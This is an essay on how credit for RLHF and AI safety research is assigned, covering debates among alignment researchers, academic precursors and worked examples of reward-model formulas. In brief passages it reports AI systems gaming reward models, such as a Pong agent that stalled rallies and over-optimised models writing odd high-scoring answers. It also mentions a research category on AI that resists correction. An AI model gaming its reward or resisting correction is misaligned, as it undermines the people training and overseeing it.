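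At least one person in the community welcomed the acceleration. In an earlier forum thread started by Sam Marks, an alignment researcher now at Anthropic, participants discussed whether to leave RLHF to ordinary machine learning researchers and work on something more neglected. One participant found a remark by Christiano "heartwarming" because it implied that safety researchers had helped speed up the adoption of a method that looked safer than the alternatives. The commenter wrote that a decade earlier nobody could see how to write human values into a reward function, and that now companies would obviously use something like RLHF.

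The remark shows that people could take comfort in the claim that companies adopted RLHF sooner because of the alignment community, the same claim that alarmed Habryka. It is poor evidence about whether the claim is true, because the commenter was not an active researcher.

### A history that assigns blame

Richard Ngo joined DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021, and has since left both. In August 2026 he published *What just happened?*, a history of how alignment research became hard to tell apart from research that makes AI more capable. He says alignment researchers played a large part in the rise of all three leading AI companies.

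Ngo writes that Amodei justified building larger language models at OpenAI partly by saying that people could then discuss human values with them. Some alignment researchers joined John Schulman's work on WebGPT, a model that could look things up online, because they thought such a model would be more honest. A researcher from that period described ChatGPT to Ngo as WebGPT without the web. Few people at DeepMind thought seriously about very capable AI, and most of those who did expected it to need a body, even if only a simulated one. Irving came from OpenAI and argued for language models. He and Jack Rae started DeepMind's first large language model in 2020, and he then led Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. Anthropic presented its first assistant as a way to tackle alignment directly.

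This history complicates the defence that somebody else would have done the same work, because that somebody was often an alignment researcher at another company. If two alignment teams could each have produced a usable chatbot, removing either would have changed little, but removing both might have delayed chatbots for years. Christiano could therefore be right that his own effect was a few days, while Ngo is right that the community's effect was large. The published estimates differ widely partly because some measure one researcher's effect and others measure the whole community's.

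| Who made the estimate | What sped AI up | By how much |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work on RLHF and language models, 2017–2020 | A few days |
| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks |
| Habryka | The release of ChatGPT | 8–16 weeks |
| A commenter replying to Ngo | The alignment community as a whole | 2–4 years at most |

Ngo argues that people in the alignment community said they would advance safety faster than capability and then did the opposite, while colleagues who noticed were too polite or too frightened to object. He calls this "pessimization" and concludes that the community has lost any moral right to seek power on altruistic grounds. He bases this judgment on their conduct and does not claim to know that speeding up AI was bad for the world, because he doesn't trust himself to do that calculation.

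Ngo's explanation is motivated reasoning about counterfactuals. The past could have gone many ways without a given project, so a researcher with a salary, reputation or friendships at stake can settle on a version in which the project did no harm. One of Ngo's examples is the "overhang" argument, which Christiano used to defend RLHF: if companies hold back now, easy improvements will pile up and arrive dangerously fast later. Different people used this argument to justify faster algorithms, more investment and greater public awareness of AI, each assuming that some other bottleneck would keep progress in check. Ngo points out that if people speed up everything, no bottleneck remains.

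Ngo also finds Christiano's 2023 account defensive. Christiano had argued that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it only on good example conversations. But in 2022 Christiano and his colleagues had reported that raters preferred a model trained with RLHF to a version of GPT-3 more than 100 times its size. Beth Barnes objected that OpenAI had trained the smaller model to please those same raters, and Ngo accepted that adjusting for this could greatly reduce the 100-fold figure. He still finds it suspicious that Christiano did not discuss the result.

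Ngo depends on counterfactuals too. He says that rationalisations within the alignment community drove "an enormous proportion" of the work on AI capabilities, which implies there would have been much less without them. Yet when Marks asked him to weigh the benefits of alignment research against the harms, he answered that nobody could reliably evaluate the counterfactuals. He told another critic that the field should treat appeals to such counterfactuals as rationalisation by default, unless the speaker had shown a lot of integrity. That rule would also count against much of his own account of the field's history.

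Ngo blames alignment researchers, but he also describes them very favourably. He told one reader that people who think clearly enough to take alignment seriously can produce "orders of magnitude more" progress in capabilities than equally clever mainstream researchers, even without meaning to. He also considers alignment researchers more earnest about their effect on the world than any other community of similar size. Another reader complained that he concentrates on what a few famous people said and did, and academic researchers are almost absent from his story. Ngo does limit how much influence he attributes to the community. The journalist Karen Hao has argued that only OpenAI could have produced today's large language models, and Ngo thinks she is wrong, because computing power was getting cheaper for everyone.

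### Replies and corrections

Christiano, Irving and Leike do not seem to have responded publicly to the history. According to Ngo, Christiano told him that he had not supported scaling up GPT-2, which contradicts a recent book by Sebastian Mallaby. Ngo also quotes Irving's explanation for leaving industry to join the UK's AI Security Institute. Irving wrote that safety work inside companies both improves safety and speeds up AI. He thought the arguments for accepting this were often correct but found them "uneasy to live in day to day".

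The fullest reply came from Marks, who leads Anthropic's team on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI on work that people struggle to check. He told Ngo that he would have made the same choices as Christiano, so the charge applied to his own career. Marks accepted that alignment research had made AI more commercially valuable in many of the cases Ngo described, but he thought Ngo had left out the benefits. Current models mostly don't cause the havoc they could, they reason in text that people can read, and they can help with tasks that have no easily checked answer.

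Ngo agreed that many things had gone better than expected but thought most of them were luck. This is the reverse of self-serving attribution, in which people credit success to their own efforts. But he has his own interest in the outcome, because he is trying to recruit researchers to a more theoretical approach and his best argument is the failure of the existing one.

Ngo changed his mind more because of old documents than because of other people's arguments. While preparing the history, he reread a post about the community's attitude to OpenAI and found he had strongly downvoted it, apparently because he feared alienating the company. He had also written that Amodei would not hold back an important 2020 paper on how models improve with size, but he withdrew the claim after readers pointed to evidence that the paper had gone unpublished for about six months.

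A reader also pointed to an old comment by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded an early alignment institute and is usually a severe critic of OpenAI's methods. In it, he praised a 2020 paper on using RLHF for summaries because its authors measured how hard they could push a reward model before it broke down. Ngo said the comment moved him slightly from thinking that RLHF had gone wrong in a predictable way towards thinking that it had been a reasonable bet that looks bad in hindsight.

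A researcher formerly on OpenAI's reinforcement learning team recalled arguing against several of these projects at the time, and wrote that the main lesson of Ngo's history was "i was right about all this". That may be true, but memories of dissent need as much checking as memories of agreement.

### Who founded mechanistic interpretability

Dylan Matthews, a former journalist who now works for Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety, gives a more positive account. In 2015 he went to a conference of effective altruists, people who try to do the most good with their money and careers. He was dismayed that they discussed AI more than global poverty, and wrote an article saying so. In 2026 he said he had been wrong. At the conference he had met Chris Olah, then at Google, who in Matthews's words "more or less founded" mechanistic interpretability and coined the term. Researchers in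 this field examine a neural network's internal parts to try to work out how it computes its answers.

Matthews says he does not remember everyone he talked to at the conference, but he recalls Olah; Amanda Askell, who later shaped the personality of Anthropic's Claude; and Buck Shlegeris, who founded the safety organisation Redwood Research. He may remember them because they became important, which would be survivorship bias. Neither Askell nor Shlegeris was working on AI safety full-time that year. Matthews was also admitting a mistake, and his essay is better if the people he underestimated turned out to be remarkable.

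Researchers were looking inside neural networks long before Olah. A 1995 survey by Robert Andrews, Joachim Diederich and Alan Tickle covered methods of extracting readable rules from trained networks, some of which worked through the network unit by unit. In 2009, Dumitru Erhan and colleagues in Montreal searched for the input that most activated a given unit, to see what it had learned to detect. Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus at New York University published work in 2013 that traced a unit's activity back to the parts of a photograph that had caused it, and they used what they saw to improve the network. In 2017, David Bau, Bolei Zhou and colleagues at MIT introduced network dissection, which compares the activity of single units with images in which people have labelled objects, textures and colours, and counts the units that match a concept.

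In their 2017 article on visualising features, Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert credited Erhan's group with the core idea. In 2020, Olah and his colleagues at OpenAI added an account of how units work together. They traced the connections between units and found, for example, that a unit for detecting cars drew on others that detected windows, car bodies and wheels, and responded most strongly when the windows were at the top and the wheels at the bottom. They called such a group of connected units a circuit.

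"Founded" is therefore a reasonable word for the study of circuits and the community that formed around the new name, but not for the practice of examining what a network's parts do. Ngo, who admires Olah's early work, says it is hard to remember how firmly machine learning researchers treated networks as black boxes before it. That may be true of most of them, but the groups in Montreal, New York and MIT are clear exceptions, and a history that starts with the term "mechanistic interpretability" will leave them out.

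Some of Matthews's readers doubted that the alignment community had made much difference. One of them, Henry, argued that companies would have studied the insides of their models anyway, because customers do not want a product that nobody understands. He admitted that he knew little about the field and did not want his ego hurt by having been wrong about it. Another reader replied with a rough count of citations to recent interpretability papers, in which Anthropic and Google DeepMind had more than OpenAI and far more than everyone else. The count is evidence of who does this work now, but not of whether anyone would have done it without the alignment community.

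One defender of the alignment community conceded that, for individual examples, it is hard to know whether somebody else would have done the work anyway, but thought the community had influenced so many important projects that its overall effect was clear. A long list of examples is persuasive if the doubts about them are independent, but here the same doubt applies to much of the list.

### Does claimed influence depend on the verdict?

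People may claim more influence for their community when they think the result was good than when they think it was bad. Christiano comes closest to doing this. He writes that RLHF had a real impact on research into deeper problems, but he puts its harm at a few days and says that others would have developed it anyway. His argument about timing could justify the difference, though, and he raised the strongest objection to the benefits himself.

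The other accounts give the pattern little support. Ngo spent years in the community, thinks badly of what it did, and attributes enormous influence to it. Marks has a career to defend and still accepts much of the charge of acceleration. A looser pattern fits better, in which people attribute to the community whatever amount of influence suits their argument. Critics can do this as easily as defenders, by blaming the community for the harms and treating the benefits as luck or as something the market would have supplied. But the looser pattern comes from these same few accounts, so they can't also be used to test it. The accounts aren't independent either, since Habryka was answering Christiano, Ngo relies on Habryka, and Marks was answering Ngo.

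A survey could test both patterns by asking many researchers how many months later RLHF would have reached products if the alignment community had never existed. Half of them, chosen at random, would first read about RLHF's benefits and the other half about its harms. The true delay is the same for both groups, so any consistent difference between their answers would have to come from what they had just read.

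## What academic machine learning researchers say about their influence

Academic researchers have written little that resembles Christiano's defence of RLHF or Ngo's history of the alignment community. They usually describe their influence in a survey paper, a textbook or a staff profile, by tracing a current method back to earlier research. Some of these links exist because the later researchers drew on the earlier work, but others are only resemblances, which can arise when two groups that never met try to solve the same problem.

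A citation is some evidence that one project influenced another, though authors also cite work they discovered after finishing their own. A person who worked on both projects is better evidence, as is a formula or piece of code that the later project could not run without.

### The long history of RLHF

Lambert and colleagues trace RLHF back to 1662, but in the caption to their timeline they distinguish direct links, which mark the continuous development of a technology, from arrows, which mark "motivations and conceptual links". They also warn that their history is not a survey. The table sorts some of the history's main links by the evidence Lambert and colleagues give for them.

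| Earlier work | Connection to RLHF | Transmission or resemblance |
|---|---|---|
| *Port-Royal Logic* (1662), on weighing a good or an evil by its probability | Jeremy Bentham and Frank Ramsey later tried to measure what people want | Resemblance; the paper does not trace who read whom |
| Edward Thorndike and B. F. Skinner on animal learning | The words "reward" and "reinforcement" | Transmission of vocabulary |
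| John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's utility theorem (1947) | A justification for expressing preferences as a single number | Conceptual link; developers can train a reward model without the theorem |
| Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry on paired comparisons (1952) | A formula that turns comparisons into scores | Transmission of a formula |
| Richard Bellman's equation (1957) | The basis of many later reinforcement learning algorithms | Transmission through a series of algorithms |
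| Inverse reinforcement learning (2000) | Another way to learn a reward function from people | Resemblance; the RLHF literature rarely mentions it |

Bradley and Terry's formula is the easiest of these to find in a working system. If a reward model gives answer A the score $r_A$ and answer B the score $r_B$, the formula predicts how often raters will prefer A:

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}$$

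With scores of 2 and 1, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a 73% probability that a rater will choose the higher-scoring response. Developers adjust the reward model until it gives high probabilities to the choices that raters made. In *Lecture 8* of his 2026 course on RLHF, Lambert calls the formula the backbone of reward modelling. Developers who removed it would need another rule, but they wouldn't have to change any code if the *Port-Royal Logic* had never existed. Bradley and Terry were statisticians, though, so academic machine learning deserves little credit for this link.

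The link to Bellman is also real, but his equation may matter less to RLHF than its place in the timeline suggests. It helps a system choose an action by estimating later rewards. As Lambert and colleagues describe RLHF, a model's whole answer counts as one action and receives one score, so there are no later rewards to estimate. The algorithms still come from the same tradition as his equation. John Schulman and others at OpenAI published a popular one, proximal policy optimization, in 2017, so even the last step in this academic line took place at a company.

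Lambert does not seem to be claiming RLHF for academic machine learning. Many of the predecessors in his long history of the method are philosophers, economists, psychologists or control engineers. In the 2026 lecture he says that preferences became the core of RLHF "as the alignment community looked to optimize for complicated objectives", such as human values. This credits the alignment community with the motive, and with part of the decision to build the method around preferences.

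### The short history by the same author

Lambert has also written a much shorter history, the chapter *A Tiny History of RLHF* in his textbook. It covers three periods: reinforcement learning from preferences up to 2018, its use on language models from 2019 to 2022, and the ChatGPT era since then. It starts with TAMER and COACH, two academic methods for training a system on a person's feedback. Christiano's 2017 paper is the primary reference, followed by Leike's 2018 paper on reward modelling and Ziegler's 2019 paper on language models.

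TAMER and Christiano's paper both concern machines that learn from people's judgements. TAMER appeared nine years before Christiano's paper, and the *Port-Royal Logic* 355 years before it. Influence is therefore more plausible in TAMER's case, but this does not establish it. A student who reads the chapter in order could easily assume that each team built on the previous team's work.

Lambert says he chose recent work that led to ChatGPT, and he refers readers to surveys for the rest. That selection is sensible for a textbook, but as evidence of who deserves credit it suffers from survivorship bias, because it leaves out similar papers that led nowhere.

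Lambert's emphasis has shifted over time. In the April 2025 abstract of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) promised to start with RLHF's origins, both in recent literature and in economics, philosophy and optimal control. In a newer abstract, he starts with technical milestones in the method's "young history", which he uses to explain how people built RLHF. He still includes the longer history in a later chapter about what preferences are and why they are hard to measure, where he uses it to explain what those people took for granted.

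Either history could support a self-serving account. An academic could cite the long one to argue that OpenAI merely combined existing work, while an alignment researcher could point out that three of the short one's five works came from OpenAI or DeepMind.

### Academics who claim to have started it

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) instead traces the modern form of RLHF to 2011, when two groups independently introduced preference-based reinforcement learning, in which a system learns its goal from comparisons between behaviours rather than from numerical rewards. Eyke Hüllermeier, a co-author of the survey, belonged to one of those groups, so he has a personal interest in the 2011 date, although the survey gives equal credit to the other group, led by Riad Akrour.

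Academic researchers have some evidence that their ideas reached later work. Christiano and his co-authors used the older term, "preference-based reinforcement learning", in their 2017 paper, and they would have been less likely to use it if they hadn't known about the earlier field. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, the name "RLHF" came later, in papers from 2021 and 2022, and at first meant much the same thing. A new name can unintentionally hide older work, because a search for "RLHF" will not find a paper from 2011.

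The survey also broadens the new name, RLHF, to cover any approach in which human feedback sets the system's objective. That feedback can include ratings, corrections, advice and comments in ordinary language. Kaufmann and colleagues acknowledge that this definition is their own interpretation and that usage varies. It covers a lot of earlier research, including Christiano's own 2016 proposal to give a system feedback on only part of what it does.

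Brad Knox, who developed TAMER with Peter Stone, makes the most direct personal claim. In *Brad Knox*, his profile page for the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, he writes that his dissertation "pioneered" the RLHF approach, "now a key training step" for large language models. The dissertation used a different name for the approach, and Knox (2012), in *The Defense Talk*, gives its title as *Learning from Human-Generated Reward*.

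Knox has a good case for priority. In *TAMER*, Knox and Stone (2008) had a person score a program's moves in Tetris while the program learned to predict the scores, which is close to what a reward model does. Lambert also puts TAMER at the start of his short history. But Knox moves from his dissertation to today's language models in one sentence, without saying how one led to the other. A reader will probably assume OpenAI took the method from him. The University of Texas at Austin's *Brad Knox* page is more cautious and mentions only "pioneering work" on RLHF.

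Knox was answering a question about how his research relates to existential safety, so he had good reason to stress the connection. He also says that most of his career has been about AI alignment, and that he ended his 2012 dissertation defence by discussing how people could teach AI to align with their interests. He links to a video of the talk, which is better evidence of his early motives than his memory. The clearest academic claim to credit for RLHF therefore comes from someone who describes himself as an alignment researcher.

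Knox's claim to have pioneered RLHF in 2008 also competes with Hüllermeier's claim that two other groups originated it in 2011. If both are right, they must mean different things by the term. Knox means learning to predict a person's ratings, while Kaufmann and colleagues mean learning from a person's comparisons. Adding the two claims together therefore doesn't show how much credit academia deserves.

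### Widening the meaning of AI safety

Researchers can also change who gets credit by changing which work counts as AI safety. An early example is *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021). It divides the field into four problems: robustness, monitoring (which includes anomaly detection), alignment, and systemic safety (which covers wider hazards such as cyberattacks). This makes alignment one part of machine learning safety, with the same standing as adversarial robustness.

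"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" defines the field as research that makes machine learning more beneficial, with an emphasis on long-term and unusual risks. Its four authors came from Berkeley, Google and OpenAI, so this was not simply academics taking over the alignment community's territory. They wanted more researchers to work on those risks, and a broad definition gives more people a reason to join.

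The paper is also useful as testimony because two of the people who wrote it, Dan Hendrycks and Nicholas Carlini, had done influential early work, Hendrycks on detecting unfamiliar inputs and Carlini on attacking image classifiers. They wrote before ChatGPT, so its success could not have affected their account, which is modest. They say that defences were struggling to keep pace with attacks, that much research had concentrated on a simplified version of the problem, and that detectors for large images could still fail to recognise random noise as unusual.

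In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue that recent discussion has tied AI safety too closely to existential risk and overshadowed decades of work on reliable systems. To support this, they searched Web of Science and Scopus, two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research, on 1 November 2023. They looked for papers that combined a term for AI with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align" and with terms for stages in a system's life, such as design or deployment. They found 2,666 papers this way and another 117 by following references from 11 influential ones.

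They then removed papers that were not mainly about AI, did not state a clear need for safe AI, or applied only to a narrow field. The remaining 383, about 14% of the total, fell into eight groups by the risk they addressed. The largest group dealt with noisy data and outliers. Undesirable behaviour, such as AI that resists correction, was the smallest group and included the few papers that treat existential risk directly.

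The ranking depends partly on the search. A search for "robust" will find many papers on robustness, and the two databases leave out most preprints and all of LessWrong, as Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge. Their count is good evidence that peer-reviewed safety research covers far more than existential risk, but it does not measure influence, because a paper can be one of the 383 without having affected any AI model in use.

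Peer-reviewed work can also come from outside academia. One of the two papers they list as representative of research on controlling AI describes how OpenAI used human feedback to train language models to follow instructions. Christiano and Leike were among its authors.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh describe AI safety as a "natural extension" of older safety engineering, and say that its risks "closely mirror" those in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. These claims are about resemblance, which can exist without influence. An engineer who keeps a reactor stable and a programmer who keeps a classifier accurate both care about reliability, but they may never have read each other's work. Their review comes closer to showing that ideas passed between fields when it traces formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to check a system, to the verification of software and hardware.

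One of their findings suggests that the alignment community influenced academics. They report that early papers on training safer agents were mostly about technical difficulties in reinforcement learning, while recent ones explicitly discuss aligning machines with human goals. Academics may have taken up the alignment community's concerns, or they may only have adopted its vocabulary for work they would have done anyway.

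Redefining a field can correct the neglect of earlier work. Peter Hase, a machine learning researcher, noticed that a project at Redwood Research, Shlegeris's organisation, resembled existing academic research. Redwood had tried to stop a language model from describing physical injuries. Academics had been studying safe text generation for years, including work on text that could lead to physical harm. Hase thought the two groups had more in common than their different motives suggested. The example he linked to came out some months after Redwood's paper, so Redwood could not have drawn on it. But a history of safe text generation that began with Redwood would leave out the older academic field.

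The same relabelling can also make a paper look influential after the fact. For example, a reviewer in 2025 might class a 2009 paper on spotting faulty readings from factory sensors as AI safety research. If somebody else then writes that AI safety research gave us the classifiers that block dangerous requests, the sensor paper seems to have contributed to them, even though the people who built them may never have heard of it.

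Definitions can affect opinion polls too. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of machine learning researchers, described AI safety broadly, as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. It found that 68% of respondents wanted the field to be prioritised more, compared with 47% in a similar 2016 survey, but warns that part of the difference may come from the definitions.

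### Schmidhuber and the argument from priority

Jürgen Schmidhuber, who has worked on neural networks since the 1980s, has argued for years that the field credits the wrong people. His complaints are about the design of neural networks rather than safeguards, but they are the clearest example in machine learning of arguing that credit belongs to whoever had an idea first.

Schmidhuber (2015), in *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)*, says that the inventor of a method should get credit for inventing it, and whoever popularises it should get credit for popularising it. This basic rule is reasonable. He wants machine learning to follow mathematics, where authors must say so if their proof resembles somebody else's. By his rule, Knox could get credit for an early reward model and OpenAI for making reward models popular.

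Schmidhuber's larger claims are harder to accept. According to akmaier's *Five Months in Munich*, a 2026 reply to one of Schmidhuber's essays, he says he had the first kind of Transformer, the network design behind ChatGPT, 26 years before the Google researchers who usually get the credit. He also says that the two most frequently cited papers of all time, measured over three years, are "directly based on" work from 1991. An early date can show that he published first, but to show that later authors based their work on his, he needs evidence that they used it.

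Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, gave the usual reply in Analytics India Magazine, saying Schmidhuber believes that anyone with the germ of an idea should get the credit for everything that comes after. This is a fair objection to the phrase "directly based on", but not to the 2015 rule. LeCun also has a stake in the argument because he shared the 2018 Turing Award, and Schmidhuber attacked the reasons for that award in *Scientific Integrity and the History of Deep Learning*.

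Schmidhuber answered that facts, such as the dates on publications and patents, settle such disputes in science, and that Einstein did not build GPS. The GPS example works against his argument because Einstein's influence lies in engineers' use of his work. Clocks on GPS satellites run about 38 microseconds a day faster than clocks on the ground, and engineers correct for this with his equations. We would know he influenced GPS even if nobody had recorded when he published them.

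Schmidhuber (2022), in *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning*, calls machine learning "the science of credit assignment" and says that history involves the same problem. But learning algorithms assign credit based on what affected the result, regardless of order. If a program loses a game of chess after 40 moves, the algorithm has to work out which moves contributed to the loss. A history written this way would measure influence, which is closer to what LeCun wanted.

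### Whether academics claim less

Explicit overclaiming about safeguards is harder to find among academics than among alignment researchers. Knox's sentence is the best example here, and it is mild. None of these academics estimates how many months later RLHF would have arrived without them, as Christiano and Habryka tried to do for ChatGPT. Nor does any of them claim anything as large as Ngo's "enormous proportion" of the work on AI capabilities.

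Academics may appear to overclaim less only because they have had fewer occasions to do it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that alignment researchers have written 50 retrospectives and exaggerated in ten, while academics have written five and exaggerated in two. Readers would find five times as many exaggerations from alignment researchers, even though an academic's retrospective would be twice as likely to contain one.

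Academic claims of credit are also harder to recognise. A survey author who chooses 2011 as the start of a field is making one, but it looks like background. Words such as "roots", "extension" and "culmination" suggest influence without stating how much, so nobody can disprove them. Critics can at least dispute Christiano's estimate of a few days, though it may be a wild guess.

The two communities also had different reasons to write. Alignment researchers often choose projects by how much difference they expect to make, so they are used to asking what would have happened without them. They have also had to answer criticism of the results, including the charge that RLHF started a commercial race. Nobody seems to have made that charge against Knox and Stone, whose program played Tetris.

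## Learning from human feedback: what the papers of the time show

Everyone who has written a history of RLHF since 2022 knew how well it had worked. The researchers who developed it wrote their papers before they knew this, and they listed the earlier work they had drawn on. Papers are biased too, because reviewers reward novelty and authors tend to stress whatever sets their method apart. So when authors write that their method follows somebody else's, that is good evidence that it does.

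### How the method works

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version of RLHF that led to ChatGPT. OpenAI started from GPT-3, which it had trained to predict the next word of a text, and produced InstructGPT, which follows instructions. About 40 contractors first wrote good answers to sample prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. This stage, called supervised fine-tuning, comes before the steps that make the method RLHF.

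The contractors next ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each prompt from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers supplies 36 pairwise comparisons.

OpenAI then fitted the reward model to these comparisons with the Bradley-Terry formula, which can also take this form:

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose someone asks why the sky is blue, and an early version of the reward model scores answer A at 0.2 and answer B at 0.7. The formula then predicts a 38% chance that a rater will prefer A. If the rater does prefer A, the error is the negative logarithm of that probability, −ln 0.38, or 0.97. Training changes the reward model to reduce this error, which raises A's score and lowers B's. If the scores end up at 0.8 and 0.1, the predicted probability rises to 67% and the error falls to 0.40.

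Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm trains the language model to write answers that score well. OpenAI used proximal policy optimization (PPO). The danger at this stage is that the reward model is reliable only for text like the text that raters have judged, so a language model under enough pressure to score well will produce odd answers that score highly and read badly. OpenAI therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

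$$\text{adjusted score} = r(x,y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer, $\pi$ is the probability of that answer under the model in training, and $\pi_0$ is its probability under the starting model. $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty and was 0.02 for InstructGPT. Suppose answer A has a score of 0.8 and is 100 tokens long, where a token is a word or a piece of one. If training has made each token 10% more likely than under the starting model, the logarithm of $\pi/\pi_0$ is 100 × ln 1.1, or 9.5. The penalty is then 0.02 × 9.5, or 0.19, and the adjusted score is 0.61.

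### Approval by button press

TAMER, the method with which Lambert begins his short history, came from the computer science department of the University of Texas at Austin. Knox and Stone (2009) justified the method in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* by pointing out that programs that learn by trial and error can need thousands of trials, and that a self-driving car should not learn by crashing into barriers. They also wanted people to be able to teach a task they know even if they can't program. The car example is about ordinary engineering safety, not very capable future AI.

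TAMER's trainers signalled approval or disapproval, for instance by pressing a button, and the program took the action for which it predicted the most approval. Knox and Stone cited earlier systems that learned from people's reactions, including Cobot, a software agent that adapted to the members of an online community, and an agent in a virtual kitchen. Both used a person's signal directly as a reward. Knox and Stone added a learned model of the signal, so the program could keep acting on the trainer's preferences after the trainer had left.

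Knox's claim to have been early holds up for this part of RLHF, although his model was far simpler than a modern reward model. In the 2009 experiments, it was a weighted sum of features the researchers chose.

### From scores to comparisons

Trainers who score a program's behaviour probably raise their standards as it improves, so behaviour that earned approval in the first minute may earn none in the tenth. Knox and Stone suspected this but had not tested it. A trainer who only has to choose the better of two attempts avoids some of this problem.

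Three academic groups brought comparisons into reinforcement learning in 2011 and 2012. Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag, who worked near Paris, developed a method for robots in 2011. An expert can hardly demonstrate what each robot in a swarm should do, or write a reward function for it, but can still watch two attempts and say which was better. In their method, the robot tries a behaviour and the expert ranks it against earlier ones. A program uses the rankings to estimate how good other behaviours would be, and the robot uses the estimate to choose what to try next. The method would be close to RLHF if a large neural network replaced the robot's controller.

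Johannes Fürnkranz, Eyke Hüllermeier and colleagues, in Darmstadt and Marburg, objected that numerical rewards are often arbitrary. One of their examples was a simulated cancer trial in which somebody had to decide how many points to deduct for a patient's death. Their program learned to rank the actions available in each situation, so nobody had to choose such a number. At Oregon State University, Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli worked on asking for preferences between short stretches of behaviour, and tested the idea with a simulated human judge.

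The three groups did this work to control machines whose goals people found hard to write down, not to do alignment research. Alignment researchers later worried about the same problem on a larger scale.

### The 2017 paper

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) cited all three groups. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei listed OpenAI as their affiliation, and Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg listed DeepMind. Tom Brown, the sixth author, gave only a personal email address.

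"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences", published in 2017, begins with a practical problem. Reinforcement learning had succeeded mostly where somebody could write down the goal, as in a game with a score, but no one knew how to write a formula for scrambling an egg. The paper then connects this difficulty with worries about AI whose objectives conflict with human values, citing Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, an article by Stuart Russell, and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who also co-wrote the 2017 paper, had written with others.

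In the experiments reported in "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017), a person watched two video clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one, usually within three to five seconds. These choices trained a reward model while the agent was already learning from that model's scores, and people kept making new comparisons as the agent's behaviour changed.

| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
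|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robotics tasks | 700 per task | Nearly as good as training on the true score |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | Mixed: better than one standard algorithm with the true score on the driving game Enduro, but stuck on the first level of Qbert |
| A backflip by a simulated one-legged robot | 900, in under an hour | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
| Keeping level with other cars in Enduro | About 1,300 | Almost level for much of the time, though changes of background confused the agent |

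Contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm gave most of the feedback on the standard tasks, but the researchers judged two of the robotics tasks themselves, along with the backflips and the other new behaviours. Each result with human feedback comes from a single run. The paper is therefore good evidence that the method could work, but weaker evidence of how reliably it worked with ordinary raters.

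Cost was central to the argument. Christiano and colleagues estimated that, for an Atari game, a day's computing cost about $25 and 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. Human feedback had therefore become cheap enough that using even less of it would save little.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" also describes what happens when a reward model falls out of date. In one test, the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout. On Pong, a simple table-tennis game, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to win any, and the rallies went on indefinitely.

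Christiano and colleagues openly credited earlier work. They wrote that their algorithm "follows the same basic approach" as Akrour's work of 2012 and 2014, and that their way of asking for comparisons closely followed Wilson's. They considered TAMER's algorithm less similar to theirs, but noted that it also learned a reward function, in much simpler settings.

The 2017 team claimed scale as its contribution. Akrour's group had worked on small problems, with at most four degrees of freedom in the continuous ones, and had relied on hand-chosen features. The 2017 team controlled simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom and used no hand-chosen features for the Atari games. It collected about 100 times as many comparisons as Akrour's group but used less than ten times as much human time, because people can judge a short clip quickly.

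This settles a good part of the priority dispute. The basic approach came from academia, and the alignment researchers who made it work on deep neural networks said so at the time. Christiano's 2023 account leaves out Akrour and Wilson, but the 2017 paper makes it hard to believe he meant to hide them. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike's 2018 alignment agenda, also cites the paper by Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier.

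### Human ratings of text

University researchers were already working on text when the 2017 paper came out. That summer, Khanh Nguyen, Hal Daumé III and Jordan Boyd-Graber at the University of Maryland described machine translation as a natural candidate for "reinforcement learning from human feedback". They used the phrase about four years before the papers that Kaufmann and colleagues trace the name to. However, they simulated the feedback with a program that scored each translation and then distorted the score to imitate how coarse and inconsistent human ratings are.

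In 2018, Julia Kreutzer, Joshua Uyheng and Stefan Riezler collected ratings of 800 translations from real people and trained a model to predict the ratings. They used its predictions as the reward for a neural translation system, which improved. Their method had all the main parts of RLHF for text except the comparisons. They had tried comparisons too, but found that a model learned more easily from ratings on a five-point scale.

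In 2019, Natasha Jaques and colleagues at MIT and Google trained chatbots on signs of approval that people give without being asked, such as laughter or a cheerful tone in their replies. Their more important contribution to RLHF was the drift penalty. Jaques had used one in 2017, with colleagues at Google and two universities, to improve a program that composed melodies without letting it forget what it had learned from real music.

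In September 2019, Florian Böhm, Yang Gao and colleagues, mostly at the Technical University of Darmstadt, published a paper on automatic summarisation. Researchers usually scored a summary automatically by how many words it shared with one written by a person, although such scores often disagree with human opinion. Böhm and Gao's group learned a reward function from human ratings of 2,500 summaries and used it to train a summariser.

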